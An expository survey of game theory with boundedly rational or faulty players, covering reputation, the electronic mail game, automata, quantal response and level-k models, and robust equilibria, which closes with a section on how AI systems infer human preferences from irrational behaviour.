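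Suppose the grower and her neighbour pack their fruit for the same buyer. Each earns 2 a week if both use new crates, 1 if both use old crates, and nothing if the crates don't match. Both want the new crates, but if each expects the other to use old ones for ever, neither has a reason to change. Repeating the game doesn't remove this equilibrium.

Now suppose each player assigns a small probability to the other being an automaton. Neither knows which automaton it would be, but its choices would depend only on its opponent's last few moves, say the last five. The possibilities include every automaton that always makes the same choice. Aumann and Sorin prove that this game has equilibria in which neither player randomises. As the game gets longer and the probability of an automaton gets smaller, each player's payoff in every such equilibrium approaches 2 a week.

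To see why, suppose the two were stuck in an equilibrium where both use old crates. The neighbour could start using new crates every week. A rational neighbour wouldn't do that in this equilibrium, so the grower would conclude that he was an automaton. She would then try different moves to find out which automaton he was, discover that he always used new crates, and switch to them herself. After a few bad weeks he would be earning 2 instead of 1, so staying with old crates can't have been his best strategy.

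The automata need short memories so that the grower will risk experimenting. If one of them might punish a single wrong move for ever, she could be too frightened to try anything and would stay with the old crates. Aumann and Sorin first expected that limiting the automata's complexity would be enough, but this turned out to be false. The theorem also fails if players can randomise, even in very simple games.

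The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates. Aumann and Sorin say that without common interests there are in general no equilibria of the required kind.

### Choosing the irrational type

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that the 1982 result depends heavily on its use of tit-for-tat as the irrational type. By the folk theorem, two patient players who repeat a game forever can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the other can hold them to. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that players in a long but finite game can come as close as we like to any of these payoffs, however small the probability of irrationality, if we choose the irrational types to suit.

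A simple construction for the prisoner's dilemma starts with an unfair arrangement in which both growers cooperate for two weeks, the neighbour alone defects in the third, and the pattern then repeats. The grower averages a third of a point per week and the neighbour about 1.17. Each player has a 10% chance of being a type that follows this pattern until somebody departs from it and then defects forever. If one player departs from it, the other concludes that this player is rational, and both defect from then on.

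A rational grower who breaks the pattern gets at most 1.5 and then nothing. If she keeps to it and her neighbour is the irrational type, which has a 10% chance, she collects about a third of a point for every week left. If her neighbour is rational, at worst she loses 1 and then gets 0. With n weeks left, keeping to the pattern is worth at least about 0.1 × n/3 − 0.9, which is more than 1.5 when n is above roughly 75. She therefore lets her neighbour exploit her every third week until near the end of the game, even though her neighbour is probably rational.

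Other games need a more elaborate irrational type, because players can sometimes hold each other below their payoffs in a single-round equilibrium. This type punishes a departure for a fixed number of rounds and saves some of its punishments for the end of the game, when a rational player's threats would no longer be credible.

These theorems are consistent with the one about tit-for-tat. If tit-for-tat is the only irrational type, every equilibrium is cooperative in a long enough game. But someone who predicts cooperation needs a reason to think that players consider themselves more likely to face tit-for-tat than, say, a neighbour who insists on exploiting them every third week, and the payoffs don't provide one. Fudenberg and Maskin think the approach may still be useful to people willing to say which kinds of irrationality are plausible, since they can then argue for some equilibria over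 others. The folk theorem for bounded inductive agents also gives no reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

### The electronic mail game

In the repeated dilemma, common knowledge of rationality makes cooperation impossible. It can also prevent two people from coordinating even when they want the same thing. Computer scientists illustrate this with two generals on opposite hills. The generals will win if they attack together and suffer a disaster if only one attacks. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. However many messages get through, the last sender can't be sure that his message arrived, so they never have common knowledge of the plan. In simple models, rational generals therefore never attack.

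In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned this into a game with probabilities and payoffs. Lederman analyses a close variant in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017). Two players, Row and Column, each choose A or B. A coin toss decides whether the game is good or bad. A always pays 0. B pays 1 if the game is good and the other player also chooses B, and −2 otherwise.

Only Row learns how the coin landed. If the game is good, Row's computer sends a message to Column's, and the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message fails to arrive. Every message has a 10% chance of failing. When the exchange ends, each player sees how many messages their own computer sent.

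If Column's computer sent nothing, either the game is bad (probability 10/11) or the first message failed (1/11). Row will choose A in the bad game, so Column's expected payoff from B is at most −2 × 10/11 + 1/11, or about −1.73, and Column chooses A.

If Row's computer sent one message, either that message failed (with probability 10/19) or Column's reply did (9/19). If the message failed, Column's computer sent nothing, so Column chooses A. B is therefore worth at most −2 × 10/19 + 9/19 to Row, about −0.58, and Row also chooses A. The same calculation then applies to Column after one message, to Row after two, and so on. Players with common knowledge of rationality never choose B, even after a hundred messages, when both know that the game is good.

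Rubinstein himself found this highly counterintuitive. In laboratory versions, people often choose B after only a few messages.

### Coordination without common knowledge of rationality

Lederman accepts the mathematics but argues that we should give up one of its assumptions. Each step of the argument uses one more layer of knowledge about rationality, and he thinks real people's knowledge stops after some number of layers. To show that this limit is enough to remove the paradox, he builds a model with two possible types of each player.

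| Type | Whom this type expects to face | Chooses B after sending |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | certainly Column 1 | 1 or more messages |
| Row 2 | Column 1 (60%) or Column 2 (40%) | 2 or more |
| Column 1 | Row 1 (60%) or Row 2 (40%) | 1 or more |
| Column 2 | certainly Row 2 | 2 or more |

Row 1 is the only irrational type, and its only mistake is to choose B after one message, when it should expect a payoff of −0.58. Column 1 assigns probability 0.6 to facing Row 1, which gives it a good reason to choose B after one message. B yields 1 against Row 1 and an average of −0.58 against Row 2, so Column 1 expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.58, or about 0.37. After two messages, Row 2 can make the same calculation about Column 1 and Column 2. After two messages, Column 2 is certain that Row 2 has sent at least two and will choose B.

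Suppose the actual players are Row 2 and Column 2. Both are rational and each is certain that the other is, yet they coordinate on B once each has sent two messages. Row 2 thinks Column may well be a type that expects an irrational opponent, so the players lack only a further layer of certainty about each other's rationality. Lederman says we can extend the model so that any finite number of these layers holds and the players still coordinate.

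He models the generals similarly. They have never met, and each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will attack regardless of the danger. Each then sends a note saying that he will attack only if he believes that the other will. Each now believes that the other is rational, and believes that they both believe this, but lacks the further belief that they both hold this second belief. It can therefore be rational for them to attack.

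One could object that the generals can't attack if we add common belief in rationality to the story. Lederman agrees, but says that this is no longer paradoxical, because our intuition that attacking could make sense is about people like us, not agents with infinitely many beliefs about each other's rationality. He compares the assumption to the point masses of classical physics. They are convenient and often harmless, but an engineer shouldn't conclude from them that bridges have no length. A rational person needn't be certain that other people are rational, just as she needn't be certain of the laws of physics.

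The result still depends on which mistake the irrational type makes. If Row 1 always chose A, nobody in the model would ever choose B. A modeler can therefore change the outcome by choosing a different irrational type, as Fudenberg and Maskin showed for the repeated dilemma. This matters less for Lederman's purpose, because he wants to show that rational people can coordinate without common knowledge, and one suitable type is enough for that. Predicting when they will coordinate would require evidence about the types that people actually expect.

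Lederman does not claim that common knowledge of rationality must be the assumption at fault. The proof about the generals also assumes common knowledge of other things, for example that the generals put their separate beliefs together, and dropping that assumption would also block the proof. The economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson respond differently to the electronic mail game. They note that if the computers can send only a limited number of messages, there are equilibria in which players choose B after enough messages, so the paradox may depend on an unusual way of communicating.

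Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, defends the theories that assume common knowledge while granting that ordinary people may never have it. He responds mainly to another of Lederman's arguments, in which two people look at a sailboat with a three-metre mast. For all the first person knows, the mast looks very slightly shorter to the second, and if it does, then for all the second knows, it looks slightly shorter again to the first. If they have common knowledge of this uncertainty, repeating the step enough times leads to a height below one metre. They therefore can't have common knowledge that the mast is taller than a metre, although both can plainly see that it is.

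Sbardolini replies that ideally rational people are never ignorant of each other's minds in this way. He argues that they are different in kind from us, not simplified versions of us. Theories about them therefore don't predict what we will do, but can still help us understand what it is for a group to be rational. This protects the theory from the objection that it makes false predictions about people in the electronic mail game. But Sbardolini thereby concedes Lederman's main point, that we can't infer from such models that people need common knowledge to coordinate. It also follows that we can't learn from backward induction how two actual growers will treat each other.

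### Testing the reputation account

Kreps and colleagues' explanation makes predictions about people, which Andreoni and Miller tested directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). Their experiment had four versions, and each person made 200 choices. In one version, people played 20 games of ten rounds, keeping the same opponent throughout each game. In another, they played 200 games of a single round, so nobody could build a reputation. In the other two, there was a known chance that the opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat.

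People cooperated more when they were more likely to be playing against the computer, as the theory suggests. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the reputation model predicted behaviour well, and that people's beliefs about how often opponents are altruistic may be roughly accurate.

The experiment supports the general idea but doesn't test the theorem, because ten rounds is far too short for the 236-week bound to apply. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, because some people cooperate in single-round games. Reputation and a liking for cooperation may work together. If some people cooperate because they like to, others have a real type to imitate, and the probability that a player is of that type needn't be tiny.

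Experiments have produced conflicting results on how experience affects when people first defect. If people were learning backward induction, they should defect earlier and earlier as they gain experience. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported this pattern in 1986, but Andreoni and Miller found that the first defection came later with experience. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed data from earlier experiments and confirmed that the results conflict.

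### Playing against a known robot

When two people play each other, a researcher can't easily tell whether someone defects out of distrust or by mistake. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the distrust by having people play against a computer program and telling them exactly what it would do. The program cooperated until the person defected, then defected for the rest of the game. The screen also showed the program's next move before each choice the person made.

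These games had no fixed last round. After each round, the game continued with a known, constant probability p. Each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 120 and the other player got 15. Always cooperating is worth 75/(1 − p) on average, and always defecting is worth 120 + 30p/(1 − p), so cooperation is better exactly when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.7, cooperating is worth 250 points and defecting 190, while at p = 0.4 they are worth 125 and 140. Because p is constant, a player who is right to cooperate in the first round is right to cooperate in every round.

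The main samples were 100 university students and 149 people recruited online. Each person played 24 games and made 48 choices in total. Two of the students and one of the online participants made the best choice every time. Perfect play is a strict standard, since someone who chose correctly 95% of the time would make 48 correct choices in a row only about 9% of the time. But only about one person in ten in either sample got at least 42 right. In a further sample of students, whose games tended to last longer, 3% played perfectly.

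People responded to the chance of another round. Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from about 10% at p = 0.1 to 76% at p = 0.7. But at p = 0.4, more than half of each sample cooperated even though defecting was better. They can't have been trying to build a reputation, because they knew the program followed a fixed rule.

About half the people in each main sample also cooperated at least once after they had defected, which could only lose them points. Others cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently guessing that the game was about to end. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing, and it became more common with experience. In games between two people, a defection after mutual cooperation may be the same kind of gamble, though researchers have sometimes treated it as a slip. People who scored higher on a test with questions like the bat-and-ball problem earned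 more and were less likely to cooperate after defecting.

The experiment doesn't test backward induction or the tit-for-tat theorem, because its games had no known last round. But it does bear on their shared assumption that players are certainly, or almost certainly, rational. Most people made mistakes that lowered their payoffs even when they didn't have to work out what an opponent would do, so an opponent would be wrong to think they were unlikely to be irrational. Their mistakes also don't look like those of an irrational type that follows a fixed rule. A player who sometimes returns to cooperation for no reason, and sometimes gambles on when the game will end, is neither a tit-for-tat player nor a rational player imitating one.

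## Equilibrium among players who are limited or faulty

The people in Duffy and colleagues' experiment made several kinds of mistakes, and no single irrational type would describe them all. Game theorists can change the definition of equilibrium, rather than list types, to allow for players who have limited computation, make mistakes, or might do anything.

They start from John Nash's definition. A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, and it may include random choices. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Write uᵢ for player i's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. The list s is a Nash equilibrium if

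uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ.

Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. The two growers who pack fruit for the same buyer have one equilibrium in which both use new crates and another in which both use old ones.

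In equilibrium, each player has correct beliefs about what the others are doing and responds as well as possible. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, asks how players could form correct beliefs in a game they play only once. He also objects that the definition ignores the resources that computation takes and the possibility of faulty players.

### Players with little memory

A strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma has to specify a move after every possible history. Over ten weeks, there are 1,023 possible histories of the neighbour's moves, so the fruit grower has 2¹⁰²³ strategies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, remarks that writing down the number of strategies for a hundred rounds would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. In 1985, he examined what happens if players can use only strategies that a small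 finite automaton can carry out.

A finite automaton is a simple model of a computer with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and its next state depends only on its current state and the other player's move. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

Suppose the grower and her neighbour can lend each other pickers in each of 100 weeks, and each uses an automaton with at most 99 states. If the neighbour plays tit-for-tat, the grower gets 100 by always cooperating. She can do better only by cooperating for 99 weeks and defecting in the last, which yields 100.5. To count the weeks, her automaton would need 99 cooperating states and one defecting state, one more state than it can have. With fewer cooperating states, it would return to an earlier state before the last week and keep cooperating. Tit-for-tat on both sides is therefore an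 equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states the general condition that the automata have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

This limit is stricter than it sounds, because a machine with only seven on-off switches has 128 states, enough to count the weeks. But Neyman's theorem also covers automata that can count the rounds. For any whole number k, if the game has enough rounds T and each automaton's maximum size is between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from constant cooperation. In this equilibrium, both players have to remember a short series of random moves, which takes up many of their states.

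A later version of the theorem requires only one player to be limited in this way. That player's memory, measured in switches, must be small compared with the number of rounds. If both players have enough memory to store the whole history of the game, they defect throughout, as backward induction predicts.

Unlike the theory of reputation, this explanation works even if neither player doubts that the other is rational. But it has the same weakness as the folk theorem, because it permits cooperation without predicting it. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, and so are arrangements in which one player regularly exploits the other.

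### Paying for computation

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) object that Neyman's strategies are too complicated to explain why ordinary people cooperate. In their theory, each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on the moves and the complexity of the programs. Complexity can reflect running time, memory, the length of the program or the effort of replacing a familiar program.

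Halpern and Pass apply this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and −3 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Each program receives the opponent's last move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points but requires the player to keep track of the round. Halpern and Pass assume that a point in round m is worth δᵐ points at the start, with δ between 0.5 and 1. In a game of N rounds, where N is more than 2, both players using tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if the penalty for using memory is at least 2δᴺ points.

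If δ is 0.95, a charge of 0.012 is enough for 100 rounds, but ten rounds would need a charge of about 1.2. Counting to ten takes little effort, so this explanation suits long games better than the ten-round games that Andreoni and Miller studied. Halpern and Pass propose testing it by showing players how many rounds remain. If this changed their behaviour, it would suggest that keeping count had been a burden.

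Reducing players' payoffs for the computation they use can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Using a program that always makes the same move reduces a player's payoff by 1, and using one that randomises reduces it by 2. If both players choose each move a third of the time, each averages 0 − 2 = −2. But a player who always chose rock would average 0 − 1 = −1, so randomising can't be the best response.

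Whatever the opponent does, the payoff from a random mixture of moves is an average of the payoffs from the separate moves, so at least one of those moves does as well as the mixture and avoids the extra penalty for randomising. Neither player can therefore randomise in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one player isn't winning and would gain by switching to the move that beats the opponent's, so the game has no equilibrium.

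The problem can arise even if players incur no direct penalty for randomising. A program that uses a limited number of fair coin tosses can't produce a probability of exactly one third, because all its probabilities are fractions whose denominator is a power of two. It can come extremely close, though, so there are strategies from which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching. Halpern and Pass also prove that, under suitable conditions, an equilibrium always exists if randomising carries no penalty.

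They use the effort of randomising to explain why tennis players switch between serving left and right too often, as Walker and Wooders reported in 2001. A receiver could exploit this pattern, but detecting it takes concentration. If that effort outweighs what the receiver would gain, the server has no reason to randomise better.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their theory can make almost any set of strategies an equilibrium if every alternative carries a large enough penalty. To explain what someone does, we therefore need independent evidence of the penalties. They also assume that players already know how every program performs and what penalty it carries, and that finding the best one carries no penalty. This makes sense for players with long experience of a game, but it doesn't resolve the regress about deciding how to think.

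### Players who make mistakes

In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players try to respond well but make mistakes, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. Each player makes a Boltzmann choice with precision λ, starting from equal probabilities, and the utility of an action is its expected payoff against the others' strategies. All players respond to the others' actual choice probabilities, mistakes included, so their beliefs are correct even though their actions often aren't the best.

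Wolpert's *Information Theory* derives the same probabilities from the position of an outside observer who knows the other players' strategies and the player's average payoff. The probabilities are the observer's most cautious estimate of how the player will act.

Level-k models drop the assumption of correct beliefs. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. Every player above level 0 assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less.

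Suppose a thief will raid one of the grower's two orchards, and she can guard only one. She gets 4 if she catches him in the east orchard, 1 if she catches him in the west, and nothing if she guards the wrong one. He gets 1 if he escapes and nothing if she catches him.

In the Nash equilibrium, she guards each orchard half the time, because otherwise he would always raid the one she guards less. He raids the east with a probability q that makes her indifferent between guarding the two orchards, so 4q = 1 − q and q = 0.2.

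| Model | Grower guards east | Thief raids east |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 72% | 39% |
| Quantal response, λ = 10 | 57% | 21% |
| Level 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Level 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Level 3 | 0% | 0% |

The level-1 grower thinks the thief is equally likely to raid either orchard, so she guards the east one, which is more valuable. The level-1 thief has no preference and picks at random. The level-2 thief expects the grower to guard the east, so he raids the west. The level-3 grower anticipates this and guards the west.

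The models also make different predictions if catching the thief in the east becomes worth 9. In the Nash equilibrium, the grower still guards each orchard half the time, but the thief now raids the east 10% of the time. With quantal response and a precision of 1, the grower guards the east 89% of the time, up from 72%.

In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared Nash equilibrium with models that allow for human limits, using ten published data sets from two-player games. They fitted each model to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices less well than the other models. The best of the established models was quantal level-k, in which players reason only a limited number of steps and make mistakes, which are less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff. But its best-fitting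 parameters didn't make sense as descriptions of how people reason, and a simpler model that also combined limited reasoning with such mistakes predicted better.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices by 4,900 people in 2,416 games with two options per player. They scored each model on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the same choices gets 100%.

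| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1 with quantal response and dislike of risk | 82% |
| Level 2 with precision that varies between games | 96% |
| Levels and precision both vary between games | 97% |

Most of the improvement over the 82% model came from letting the precision vary, because people find the best response much more easily in some games than in others. Zhu and colleagues used features of the games to build an index of difficulty. In an experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in games that were harder by this index, though the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

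These are good results for quantal response and limited reasoning, but they cover a narrow range of games. People played each game once and received no feedback, so the results don't show how they would play with experience. Zhu and colleagues used only types of game with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, which excludes the game with the thief. They also predicted the share of people who chose each option, and a 70% share could mean that each person chooses it 70% of the time or that 70% of people always choose it.

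Another problem with quantal response is that multiplying all the payoffs by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the precision by that constant. A precision estimated from games played for cents may therefore not fit games played for thousands of euros.

Level-k predictions depend heavily on what level-0 players do. If the level-0 thief always raided the west, the level-1 grower would guard the west instead of the east. Richer rules for level 0 improve predictions, but Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, note that a rule with no mention of other players might still be equivalent to one that involves reasoning about them. They therefore define a class of rules that provably can't represent such reasoning. Under each rule in this class, a player scores every outcome with a single number and chooses using only those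 scores.

### Players who may do anything

In the models so far, players respond to their payoffs in some way. Computer scientists who design networks must also allow for machines that crash, send false messages or belong to an attacker. Players may also have motives that the designer left out. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, sharing files brought users no obvious benefit and some legal risk. Halpern cites a study in which almost 70% of users shared nothing, while the top 1% of sharing computers provided nearly half the responses. The people who shared may have enjoyed sharing.

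Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a definition of equilibrium for such settings in 2006. It combines two properties:

- A list of strategies is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can gain by changing their strategies together.
- It is t-immune if up to t players can do anything at all without making any of the others worse off.

An equilibrium is (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and remains k-resilient no matter what up to t other players do. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust because it guarantees only that no single player can gain by changing strategy alone.

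Halpern illustrates the difference with a group of people bargaining. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k, because nobody can get more than 2. But it isn't even 1-immune, because if one person leaves for no reason, everyone else gets 0.

Suppose each of the other people independently leaves with a probability of 1%. With m others, staying is worth 2 × 0.99ᵐ on average and leaving is worth 1. Staying is worth about 1.01 with 68 others and slightly less than 1 with 69. Anyone who cares about their average payoff should therefore leave a table of 70 people, even though everyone would do best if they all stayed.

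The rate of mistakes may also depend on the size of the group. Suppose everyone responds quantally with a precision of 5, and all behave alike. A group of two has an equilibrium in which each person leaves 0.7% of the time, and a group of six has one in which each leaves 1.2% of the time. A group of seven has no equilibrium in which people usually stay. Each person's mistakes make leaving more attractive to the others, who then leave more often, and in the only equilibrium each person leaves over 99% of the time.

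Everyone leaving is also a Nash equilibrium, and a much more robust one. Each person gets 1 by leaving, whatever the others do. A coalition can't gain by staying as long as someone outside it still leaves, so the equilibrium is (k, t)-robust whenever k + t is smaller than the size of the group. But each person gets only half of what they would get if everyone stayed.

Many games have no robust equilibrium. Adding a mediator, a trusted party that receives messages and gives instructions, can create one. For example, a group of soldiers must all attack or all retreat, but up to t of them may be traitors. If their general is loyal, they must follow the general's choice. This is easy with a mediator, who passes the general's choice on to everyone.

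Abraham and his co-authors worked out when players can replace a mediator by talking among themselves. If there are more than 3k + 3t players, they can always do it, even if they don't know each other's payoffs. Seven players are therefore enough to tolerate one selfish player and one faulty one. With cryptography and a reliable system of public keys, three players can approximate the mediator as closely as we like. The players must have limited computing power, since a player with unlimited power could break the codes.

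*SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models of cryptocurrency security, reports a result by Clement and colleagues that no protocol is (k, t)-robust if any machine may crash and communication is necessary and costly.

### What a player has to know

Each of these approaches requires different information about the other players and offers a different kind of protection.

| Approach | What it must know about the others | What it provides |
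|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | their exact strategies | nobody gains by changing strategy alone |
| Small automata | a limit on their memory | cooperation is possible, but so is defection |
| Costly computation | the cost of every program they could run | nobody gains by changing program, if an equilibrium exists |
| Quantal response | their payoffs and precision | a forecast of how often they make each mistake |
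| Level-k | how many steps they reason, and what level 0 does | a forecast, even if their beliefs are wrong |
| Robust equilibrium | how many may collude and how many may be faulty | no harm from the faulty players, whatever they do |

A forecast is more useful when mistakes are common and follow a pattern, as in Zhu and colleagues' games. The grower could use such a forecast to decide which orchard to guard. But the estimates behind it come from particular groups of people, and she would need new ones for a different population or for a computer program.

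Robust equilibrium needs much less information. In the version that *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) uses, players who follow the protocol know only the maximum numbers of selfish and faulty players. This suits a network that has to survive attackers, since an attacker can change its behaviour to defeat any forecast of it.

At the bargaining table, a small error in estimating how likely others are to leave can substantially reduce a player's payoff. If each person leaves with a probability of 0.1%, staying is worthwhile with up to 692 others, but at 5% it is worthwhile with only 13. Someone who can't tell these rates apart has a good reason to leave with the certain payoff of 1, but in a small group of reliable people, they give up almost half of what they could expect from staying.

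As a compromise, Halpern suggests protecting players against the kinds of irrationality that designers have reason to expect. He and his colleagues studied systems in which people earn tokens by working for others and spend them on services. Some people hoard tokens and others work for free. He argues that a good design should handle both, but may not need to protect as much against arbitrary behaviour.

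## AI systems that learn from and defer to irrational humans

An AI assistant has to work out what its user wants, and much of its evidence is behaviour that includes the user's mistakes, so it can't simply tolerate the user's irrationality.

In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. A reward function scores each action in each situation. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function that would let them act well. A reward function is often much shorter than a full description of the behaviour, and a machine can apply it in situations where it has never watched anyone act.

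Developers of language models use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and developers train the model to give answers that score highly.

Both methods need a rule that connects preferences with behaviour. A rule that people always choose what is best for them implies that a chess player who loses his queen by mistake wanted to lose it. Many systems therefore assume Boltzmann choice, which allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

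Suppose someone prefers going running in the evening to staying at home, by a utility difference of 1, but she gives in to temptation and stays in every time. An AI assistant starts by assigning equal probability to her preferring running by 1 and her preferring staying in by 1, and it assumes Boltzmann choice with a precision of 1. Each evening at home is then about 2.7 times as likely if she prefers staying in as it is if she prefers running. After five evenings at home, the assistant assigns more than 99% probability to her preferring to stay in.

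### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

The assistant could avoid this error if it knew how she makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't learn this from her behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a decision procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

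Every reward function fits every policy, because the planner could be one that ignores rewards and always produces π. A more worrying case is the anti-planner, written −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = π as well. For example, the fruit grower who values waiting at 70 and picking early at 60 will wait, but her behaviour has two explanations:

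| Explanation | Picking early | Waiting | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 60 | 70 | take the highest | wait |
| Anti-planner | −60 | −70 | take the lowest | wait |

Watching her for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same actions in every situation. But a machine trying to help her would protect the crop from hail if it used the first reward function. If it used the second, which values a ruined crop at 0 and a full one at −100, it would ruin the crop.

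Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards. It implies that, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the machine's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any such program into a program for the policy. Another short addition turns the program for the policy into a useless pair. One such pair has a planner that always produces the policy and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another has a planner that takes the highest immediate reward and a reward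 function that gives 1 for following the policy and 0 otherwise, as in Shah's construction for the twitching robot. These useless pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Including running time in the measure doesn't remove the problem.

They also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than these. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine, and that this influence is a mistake. They don't prove the conjecture. One objection is that the reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if people really do act by pursuing what they want with a fallible procedure.

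Even if the objection is right, it does not rule out the anti-planner, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program. Small differences in length can matter, since under the usual formal version of the preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves a theory's probability. Ten extra bits would make the anti-planner about a thousand times less likely. But the lengths depend on the programming language, and in some languages the anti-planner would be the shorter of the two, so our conclusion about whether the grower wants her fruit would depend on which language we chose.

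### Adding assumptions or other data

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these "normative assumptions". A machine would need some of them too.

Assuming that people are roughly rational rules out the anti-planner, but it doesn't rule out someone who gets a reward of 1 for following her own policy, because she is perfectly rational. We also need an assumption about rewards, such as that people care about fruit and money rather than about performing one exact series of actions. Coherence arguments depend on the same limit on outcomes.

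*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and computation. A system could then give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer, and attribute failed plans to limited planning. This assumption counts against the anti-planner, since a mind that worked hard to get what it least wanted would be wasting its effort. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that explaining biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment would work in practice, and note that it would require human goals to roughly match evolution's.

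Another option is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting confidently and might have the one hand that beats it. Alice calls. She may be calling because she wants the money and estimates from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and concludes from his manner that he will win. If her decision procedure is a program that uses only the cards and calls when she is likely to win, the first explanation is right. But we can tell this only if we know what the program's variables represent, and it is harder still to know what activity in a human brain represents.

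A system could also ask people which of their choices were mistakes, but their answers vary. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais problem in 1974, the participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

### When mistakes are informative

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that a system can deduce a person's preferences from their behaviour if it knows how they depart from rationality. This isn't always possible, even when the person is perfectly rational, because people with different preferences sometimes have the same best action.

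Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some irrational behaviour is more informative than rational behaviour because it varies more with the person's reward function. In one of their simulations, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the system had to identify which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The system therefore learned almost nothing from watching a seven-step driver, but got about half of the information it needed from watching a three-step driver.

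Boltzmann choice can help in the same way. Suppose the system is estimating whether someone prefers tea to coffee by 1 or 2 units of utility. A perfectly rational person chooses tea every time in either case. A Boltzmann chooser picks tea more often if the difference is 2, so the system can distinguish the two cases by observing enough choices, provided the chooser's precision is known.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight types of irrationality in small random environments, including optimism, short planning horizons and an illusion of control. For every type except one based on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, some degree of the bias made inference of the person's reward function more accurate than with a rational person, given enough data. The study used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so the results show what a system could learn if it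 had the right model of the person, but not how to get that model.

### The wrong model of human error

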